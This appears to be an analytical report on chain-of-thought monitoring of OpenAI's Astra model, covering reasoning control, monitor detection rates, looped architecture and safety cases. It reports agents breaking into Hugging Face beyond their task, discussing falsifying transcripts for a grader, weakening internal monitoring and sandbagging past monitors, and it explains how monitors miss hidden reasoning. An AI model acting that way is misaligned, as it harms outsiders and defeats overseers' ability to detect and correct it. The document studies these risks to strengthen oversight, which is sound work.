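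OpenAI and AISI also tested whether Astra can control the form of its reasoning when asked, for instance by using only lowercase letters. A low score is reassuring, because a model that cannot control the style of its reasoning is probably also bad at disguising the content of that reasoning. In OpenAI's tests, when the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time, Sol 16.1% and the older GPT-5.5 Thinking 1.7%. In AISI's test, Astra scored 93% and Sol 48%, and control weakened considerably over longer reasoning. AISI did not test whether Astra succeeds in evading monitors and draws no conclusion about how well it can be monitored overall.

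OpenAI does not know why this ability increased. It is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the reasoning during training, and quite confident that changes to the model's design are not the cause. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a commentary on LessWrong, questions OpenAI's account of the design. It points to recurrent depth, in which a model passes information through the same layers repeatedly before writing the next token. The suspicion is reasonable because this could let a model think more without writing it down, but only an experiment with and without the technique could show whether it is the cause.

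Another problem is that outside testers may receive summaries instead of the raw reasoning. AISI had intended to use these summaries to monitor its own cyber evaluations, but during its tests up to 80% of them were missing in long simulated cyber runs. AISI found Astra's raw reasoning compressed but generally understandable, so access to it would help.

### Why fewer alarms may not mean better behaviour

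The fall in monitorability also makes some of Astra's favourable results harder to interpret. OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with both models, using simulated tools. Its monitor detected serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's, a reduction of 53%.

According to the system card, OpenAI judged these runs from the models' chains of thought. If the monitor were about half as likely to notice misbehaviour by Astra as by the other model, it would have produced similar figures even if both models had behaved equally badly. Astra also did better in the decoy tests described earlier, which checked whether the model attacked a forbidden target, so a real improvement is likely, but the 53% is an unreliable measure of its size.

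Reviewers could check this by reading the actions in a random sample of unflagged runs from both models, without seeing the reasoning. Because serious cases are so rare, they would need either to read a very large sample or to start with runs in which an agent used a credential or changed a security setting.

### Whether current monitors would have caught the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI claims that its current monitoring system would have caught the initial activity and paged the security team more than a day before its agents broke into Hugging Face.

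The claim is plausible, partly because so many agents were involved. METR found that over 50 agents joined the main message board within a few hours of the first message on the evening of 8 July. Suppose a monitor had only a 5% chance of flagging any one of them. If the chances were independent, the probability of catching at least one of 50 would be:

1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 0.92, or 92%

A poor monitor could therefore have caught this incident, even though it would miss a lone agent 95% of the time. It might also miss the whole group if it misread the kind of reasoning the agents shared, because its chances of catching each agent would then not be independent.

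*OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, another commentary on LessWrong, argues that any reasonable monitoring would have caught the agents. That is probably true, so passing this test is weak evidence of how the system would handle a harder case.

Hindsight also weakens the evidence. OpenAI says it used hindsight in its reviews of past runs to get better at finding the kinds of behaviour seen in the incident. If it improved the live monitors in the same way, it was testing them on a case that had helped shape them, and they would probably do less well on a new incident.

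OpenAI also does not explain how it reached its conclusion, which activity it counts as the first, or how many harmless runs would have set off the same alarm. With tens of thousands of agents running, staff would have received hundreds of false alerts even if only 1% of the agents had triggered one. METR's investigation does not settle the question because checking the claims in OpenAI's report was outside its scope.

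An alert that pages staff also has to lead to a decision to stop, which the alert of 27 June did not. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* and Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) report that two OpenAI agents weakened parts of the company's monitoring during coding work in October 2026, and that neither case was given the priority level that pages security staff or was stopped automatically.

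OpenAI could make a much stronger case by freezing the monitor's settings and then testing it on incidents that played no part in its design. Transcripts from AISI's and Anthropic's incidents would be suitable if OpenAI had not already used them. The testers would mix them with ordinary cyber runs, then publish the detection rate, the number of false pages and the time until each page. To show what a careful team could have detected at the time, OpenAI could also build a version of the monitor using only records from before July and replay the July runs in order.

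### What the agents' openness shows about other models

OpenAI describes the models in the incident as "highly explicit" in their reasoning about deceiving the grader, but this covers only the attempts OpenAI observed. Its reviews relied heavily on the models' reasoning, so they were most likely to find attempts the models had written about.

METR's evidence suffers less from this problem because METR selected transcripts by what the agents had done, which was to use the message board. Many of these agents reasoned openly about the board, the attack and the fact that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". Outsiders cannot easily check how typical such remarks were, because OpenAI let METR publish only thirty excerpts of raw reasoning.

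In their reasoning, the agents openly discussed falsifying the transcripts they expected the grader to read. The transcripts alone cannot show why they did so openly. The agents may have assumed that the grader would not see their reasoning, or they may have been unable to coordinate such complicated work without writing it down. The second explanation would be more reassuring, because an agent that knew its reasoning was being read would still have to write its plans down.

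These agents ran on only two models, the internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol. The openness of their reasoning is good evidence about those two models on long, difficult cyber tasks with little chain-of-thought monitoring. It is much weaker evidence about a model that was trained differently or can do more of the work without writing anything down. Astra's reasoning revealed less than Sol's in tests only weeks later, so a developer cannot assume that the next model's reasoning will reveal as much as the last one's.

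## Whether reading reasoning is an adequate safeguard

People who argue about relying on chain-of-thought monitoring often mean different things by "relying". Some claim only that reading a model's reasoning is useful because it catches misbehaviour that other methods miss. A stronger claim is that a safety case may depend on it, so that the argument for running a test would fail if the monitor did not work. The strongest claim is that monitoring is sufficient on its own.

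Suppose testers let an agent use a package mirror that has an outside connection, and they do so only because they expect a monitor to notice any misuse. Their safety case then depends on the monitor, so they need good evidence about how often it fails to notice misuse. If they would have allowed the mirror anyway, the monitor is an additional safeguard.

### The argument for relying on it

The case for counting on a model's reasoning has four premises:

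1. Severe harm takes so much planning that a model has to write some of it down. Korbak and colleagues call this necessity.
2. Models tend to reason openly even when they don't have to, which the same paper calls propensity.
3. A monitor can understand the reasoning and recognise what is wrong with it.
4. Staff or an automatic system can stop the run before the harm happens.

A model will write out its plan if it needs to in order to carry it out, or if it simply tends to reason in writing. The monitor must then recognise the plan and staff must act in time, and some attempts will get through at each stage. Suppose 90% of attempts showed up in the reasoning, the monitor recognised 90% of those, and staff stopped 90% of the ones it recognised. About 73% of attempts would be stopped (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). Monitoring would then be a valuable addition to other safeguards, but it would be very poor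 as the only one because about 27% of attempts would get through.

### Whether hard tasks require written reasoning

The necessity premise comes from the transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models. A transformer produces each token by passing information through a fixed number of layers, probably around 100 in the largest current models, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese*. Results from a late layer can return to an early one only through the tokens the model writes, so a calculation with more successive steps than the layers allow must leave intermediate results in the text. Korbak and colleagues add that people can usually understand this text, because models first learn language by imitating human writing.

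The premise applies only to long calculations, but short ones can also be dangerous. An agent with the right access can delete a database with one command. Korbak and colleagues expect fewer harms to require written reasoning as people trust AI systems with more high-stakes tasks. Isolation helps because an agent in a tight sandbox has to find and combine several flaws before it can hurt anyone, which probably takes more reasoning than misusing access it already has.

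A model that has to write down some of its reasoning may still leave out the incriminating part. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on LessWrong, compares this to a revolutionary who knows that the secret police read his notebook but can still use it to note train times. An agent could work through the technical details of a service without writing why it wants them. A monitor told which systems are out of bounds has an advantage over the police, because it can flag the agent's interest in one of them even if the motive is never written down.

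OpenAI's tests of Astra are more direct evidence against the premise. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that some of Astra's successful simulated attacks contained no written reasoning, even at the highest reasoning settings, only tool calls (the commands a model sends to its tools). An agent learns from the result of each command, so a long attack may consist of many short decisions that each need little working memory. A monitor that also reads the commands can still follow such an attack.

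### Whether models reason openly when they do not have to

Until recently, the evidence on propensity was encouraging. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that reasoning models had difficulty controlling their chains of thought, even when they had information about the monitoring. Their control weakened with longer reasoning and with more training after the initial stage, and OpenAI thought such control was unlikely to pose a major risk at the time. Six months later, Astra showed far more control than its predecessors, so a safety case that cited the March result would have been out of date. In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reported that reinforcement learning can increase control.

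Models still reason openly. The AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Astra in simulated cyber environments to see whether it would attack third parties outside its task. Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which compromises software that other people then install, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Financial Express, AISI found that Astra often recognised the limits of the task in its reasoning and went beyond them anyway. That reasoning would have given a monitor strong evidence that the violation was deliberate, which the actions alone might not have provided.

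However, a model's propensity to write out its reasoning may fail when it matters most. OpenAI found that Astra sometimes wrote much less reasoning when it knew a monitor was reading it. *Astra is hard to monitor* reports that the reasoning shrank disproportionately when the model was doing something bad, and takes this as evidence that the model recognised its own misconduct. Tomek Korbak, the position paper's joint first author, who had since worked at OpenAI, said that the company's monitors also see the model's actions and "still work reliably".

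Seeing the actions helps less with sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms. When OpenAI instructed Astra to sandbag, it evaded even monitors designed to detect this, and the company concluded that it probably could not reliably detect covert sandbagging. This is a serious problem for capability tests, because a log of a deliberate failure can look just like a log of an honest one. Isolation doesn't help either, since the harm comes from a misleadingly low score that leads the developer to choose weaker safeguards.

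The result comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to sandbag, so it does not show how often Astra would sandbag without being told to. Testers can also compare scores on related tasks. A model that fails an easy problem after solving several harder ones of the same kind deserves a closer look, even if its reasoning shows no sign of sandbagging.

### Whether monitors can follow the text and staff can act on it

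*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) separates two things a monitor needs. Legibility is how easily a reader can follow the text, and coverage is how much of the reasoning behind the answer the text contains. The paper proposes having an ordinary language model score both from a standard prompt, which takes little enough compute to repeat throughout training. A fall in either score would be an early warning. High scores are less informative, because a model could explain its technical work fully and clearly without revealing what the work was for.

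Reasoning could become less legible without anyone intending it. Korbak and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning rewards whatever text leads to a correct result, so with enough training the reasoning may drift away from ordinary English. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) suggests that developers might train another model to translate such reasoning back. They would then have to show that the translator was accurate, which would be difficult if no person could read the original.

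Even when the text is clear and the monitor reads it correctly, the time people have to respond depends on how early the plan appears. In July, agents discussed the attack on Hugging Face for hours before it succeeded, which is plenty of time for OpenAI's current procedure of alert, check and pause. As models write less, people have less time to respond. If a model writes two sentences and then acts, they have none, and only a system that holds the action for approval could prevent the harm.

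### Whether developers should train on the reasoning

Training can make a model's reasoning less informative. OpenAI found that penalizing a model for revealing an intention to cheat taught it to hide that intention. This is the main argument for not showing chains of thought to the automated graders that score a model during training.

OpenAI considers it a mistake to grade models' chains of thought during training. When it discovered that graders had accidentally done so for some models, it investigated and concluded that the accident was unlikely to have substantially affected monitorability. Redwood Research's reviewer judged in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the accident would otherwise have caused. *Astra is hard to monitor* suggests that accidental training on chains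 of thought at Anthropic could explain why Claude models used to have much more control over their reasoning than OpenAI's models did.

An outsider who tests only the finished model would find it hard to detect such accidents. Apollo Research proposes assessments of training runs that would cover the reward signals, the training environments and the developer's response to warning signs. An assessor could then check directly whether a grader had access to the reasoning.

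Korbak and colleagues would let a developer supervise a model's reasoning if this improved alignment dramatically and reduced monitorability only slightly, so they do not support an absolute ban. They think it plausible, though far from clear, that such supervision could make a model substantially better aligned. The improvement is hard to measure, however. If developers judge alignment partly by reading the model's reasoning, training that teaches the model to write innocent reasoning will look like a success. Developers should therefore accept this trade only if the improvement also shows up in the model's actions. A ban is easier for outsiders to verify, and it seems the safer rule until developers have better measurements.

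It may also be possible to train models to reason more openly. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a training stage that rewards reasoning for its mutual information with the model's output, meaning how much the reasoning reduces a reader's uncertainty about the output. Suppose a model puts a hidden flaw in half of its programs. A reader who knows only that rate has one bit of uncertainty about whether a given program is flawed. Reasoning that always reveals whether there is a flaw removes all of that uncertainty. If the reasoning looks the same either way, the reader still has the full bit of uncertainty.

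The method needs no monitor, so the model does not learn to satisfy one. The researchers tested it on three models they had deliberately made harder to monitor, by compressing the reasoning, training against a monitor and training on invented documents. Monitorability improved in all three. These results are promising, but models with a known, artificial defect may be easier to repair than one that became harder to monitor for reasons its developer does not understand. The method also rewards reasoning that predicts the output, but a model's motive may be important for monitoring even when it does not help predict the output.

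Inc. Russia, a Russian business magazine, reports that OpenAI found in earlier research that a smaller model with long reasoning can sometimes match a larger one that writes little. The smaller model is easier to monitor but uses more computing power. A company could accept the extra computation for its everyday internal agents, but it can't substitute the smaller model in a capability test meant to measure the larger one.

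### The dispute over Astra's design

On 1 September 2026, *The Information* reported that OpenAI had built Astra with recurrent depth (also called looping), the repeated use of the same layers. Critics feared a move towards "neuralese", reasoning done in a model's internal numbers instead of in words. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) quotes Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who said that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date".

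Kahn (2026) reports in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model ...* that others were nearly as alarmed. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher quoted earlier on air gaps, said that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, called the design "potentially reckless". He pointed out that investigators had relied on the models' chains of thought to work out what happened at Hugging Face.

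OpenAI researchers accused the publication of causing undue alarm. They said the company had limited the looping so that Astra's reasoning would stay legible. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, accepted that chain-of-thought monitoring could become harder, but said this would be "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes". He promised to publish more about the design later.

Some of the alarm came from a misunderstanding. Astra does write a chain of thought, which both OpenAI and AISI have studied, although Kahn writes that a looped model's only natural-language output is its final answer. Sebastian Raschka, a machine-learning researcher, explains that looping does not by itself suppress written reasoning. It adds computation before each token, as extra layers would, so the model may need to write less. Making a model larger has the same effect.

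How much looping matters therefore depends on how much computation it adds. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* offers a way to measure this, building on work by Google DeepMind researchers. Opaque serial depth is the longest chain of successive calculations that a system can perform without passing through readable text. For a standard transformer it is roughly:

depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ h⌉ + ⌈log₂ s⌉ + 17)

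Here L is the number of layers, h is how many numbers the model uses to represent each token, s is the number of tokens it can take into account, and the half-brackets mean rounding up. A hypothetical model with 60 layers, h = 8,192 and s = 131,072 has a depth of 60 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 5,160.

| Design, using the hypothetical model | Approximate depth |
|---|---|
| 60 layers, used once per token | 5,160 |
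| The same 60 layers, looped twice | 10,320 |
| 1,000 successive steps of reasoning in internal numbers, with no text between them | 5,160,000 |

Redwood Research puts every open-source model that reasons in text at 17,000 or below. Looping this model twice would keep it within that range, though Redwood Research considers a doubling equivalent to years of ordinary growth in depth. A thousand steps without text would put the model far outside the range.

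A developer can calculate the measure before training starts, when the design is still easy to change. It does not account for training that makes the text less informative, so it cannot replace tests of monitorability. Redwood Research wants companies to disclose their models' depth, and disclosing Astra's would settle much of the argument about its design.

Several of the experts Kahn interviewed worried more about the precedent than about Astra. Looping can match a standard model's performance with 50% to 90% less computing power, according to studies Kahn cites, so competitors have a strong reason to copy it and go further. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, told Pachocki that others might go further even if OpenAI did not, and urged him to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

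This concern is better supported than the claim that Astra's design had already made its reasoning unreadable. A small amount of looping may do little harm, but there is no agreed limit. OpenAI found in its own November study that some architectural changes improve a model's ability to reason without writing. Design therefore cannot be ruled out as a factor, though the published summary does not specify how much it contributed in Astra's case.

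Disclosure may be easier to obtain than a limit on looping. In *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, Constantin (2026) points out that Pachocki has warned against a race into unmonitorability. He also joined Korbak and colleagues in a 2025 paper asking developers to evaluate monitorability and publish the results. OpenAI did report the decline in Astra's monitorability. Constantin adds that under the European Union's code of practice, such reports become filings to the EU's AI Office, which would let a regulator compare companies.

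### What developers say they rely on

OpenAI ranks monitoring behind alignment for released models, but in November it called monitorability a core pillar of its safety cases. These statements are compatible because monitorability can include watching actions and internal activations, and because a released model has finished its alignment training. However, OpenAI also acknowledged in November that it had so far relied on chains of thought.

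OpenAI admits that chains of thought are becoming less dependable. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes Pachocki, who writes in his essay *An Alien Mind* that "our ability to rely on CoT monitoring is progressively diminishing". According to Astra's system card, similar declines in future models would soon leave OpenAI much less confident that it can detect many kinds of misaligned behaviour. The company is studying whether it can reverse the increase in control, and it wants auditing methods that do not depend on the chain of thought.

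Staff of Anthropic and Google DeepMind also signed the paper by Korbak and colleagues, but as individuals, so the paper does not commit either company. Researchers at Google DeepMind have tried to measure how much a model can reason without text, while researchers at Anthropic have developed natural language autoencoders, which describe a model's internal activations in words. Redwood Research does not count such descriptions as readable reasoning when training has strongly optimised them to carry information about the activations, because the words may then lose their ordinary meanings.

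### How the alternatives compare

Other methods avoid some of the weaknesses of reading the reasoning, but they have their own:

| Method | What it examines | Main cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading reasoning and actions | Text, commands and results | Computing power, about a fifth of that used by the monitored work at OpenAI | The model leaves its purpose out and the actions look innocent |
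| Monitoring actions alone | Commands, results and network traffic | Less computing power, because there is less to read | It misses deliberate failure, and may detect a plan only once it is under way |
| Activation classifiers | The model's internal numbers | Little computing power, but developers need examples to train them | The behaviour differs from the examples, and the score doesn't explain itself |
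| Interpretability audits | How the model works internally, usually outside the run | Specialists' time | The methods are immature, and the model may behave differently in the run |
| Stronger isolation | Nothing, since it limits what the agent can reach | Engineering work, slower research and less realistic tests | An unknown flaw or a wrong setting opens a way out |

In December 2025, OpenAI found that monitoring reasoning worked much better than monitoring actions alone, but the advantage may be smaller for Astra. Monitoring actions will remain necessary either way, because an agent can affect the outside world only through its actions.

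Activation classifiers are the most promising addition because they can respond even when a model writes nothing. They formed the first stage of OpenAI's monitoring system in August, so *Astra is hard to monitor* overlooks them when it claims that OpenAI uses no other technique that looks inside the model. Because the later stages can dismiss a correct alarm, a strong classifier signal should be enough by itself to hold a risky action.

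Interpretability audits are further from everyday use. In 2025, Korbak and colleagues expected that making them reliable enough to oversee agents would require more research breakthroughs. An audit before a dangerous run could still be worthwhile if it found a hidden tendency to sandbag, which isolation and action logs are poorly suited to detecting.

Isolation has a great advantage in preventing harm to outsiders because it works even when nobody understands the model's intentions. A second monitor adds less protection than it appears to if it reads the same text as the first, because neither can detect a plan that the text leaves out. Money for another layer is better spent on one that uses different evidence, or on strengthening the isolation.

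### What a safety case may count on

It is well established that reading a model's reasoning is useful. OpenAI was using it before the July incident to detect reward hacking and misbehaviour by its internal agents, and investigators learned much of what they know about the incident from it. A method that may stop working next year can still catch something today, so the arguments about fragility do not refute this claim. A more relevant objection is that monitoring creates false confidence. The remedy is to publish what the monitor misses, because switching it off would also lose the cases it catches.

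Existing evidence shows that reading a model's reasoning is not a sufficient safeguard on its own. Astra has completed simulated attacks without written reasoning and can deliberately underperform without being detected when told to. Korbak and colleagues want developers to invest in the method, but only as an addition to other safety work.

Most of the disagreement concerns the safety case, where whether a model needs to write out its reasoning matters much more than whether it tends to. That tendency can disappear between one model and the next, or when the model learns about the monitor. Testers can measure whether a model is unable to do the task without writing. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* makes this inability a condition for relying on chain-of-thought monitoring, along with preserving readable reasoning. Developers must show that a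 model cannot cause a catastrophe with the thinking it can do in a single pass through its layers.

For one evaluation, this means testing the exact version of the model on the forbidden actions that matter in that environment, with its written reasoning switched off. If the model fails at all of them, even with many attempts and good tools, the safety case may rest partly on a monitor that has caught the same model in adversarial tests. This justification should lapse when the model changes. If the model succeeds at any of the actions without written reasoning, the approvers should assume that the monitor will detect no plan, and approve the run only if the other barriers would be enough without the monitor.

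By that standard, a safety case for testing Astra could rely partly on the monitor to catch a long operation that needs extended planning, such as the July attack, but it should not rely on the monitor to stop a short attack through a connection the testers left open.
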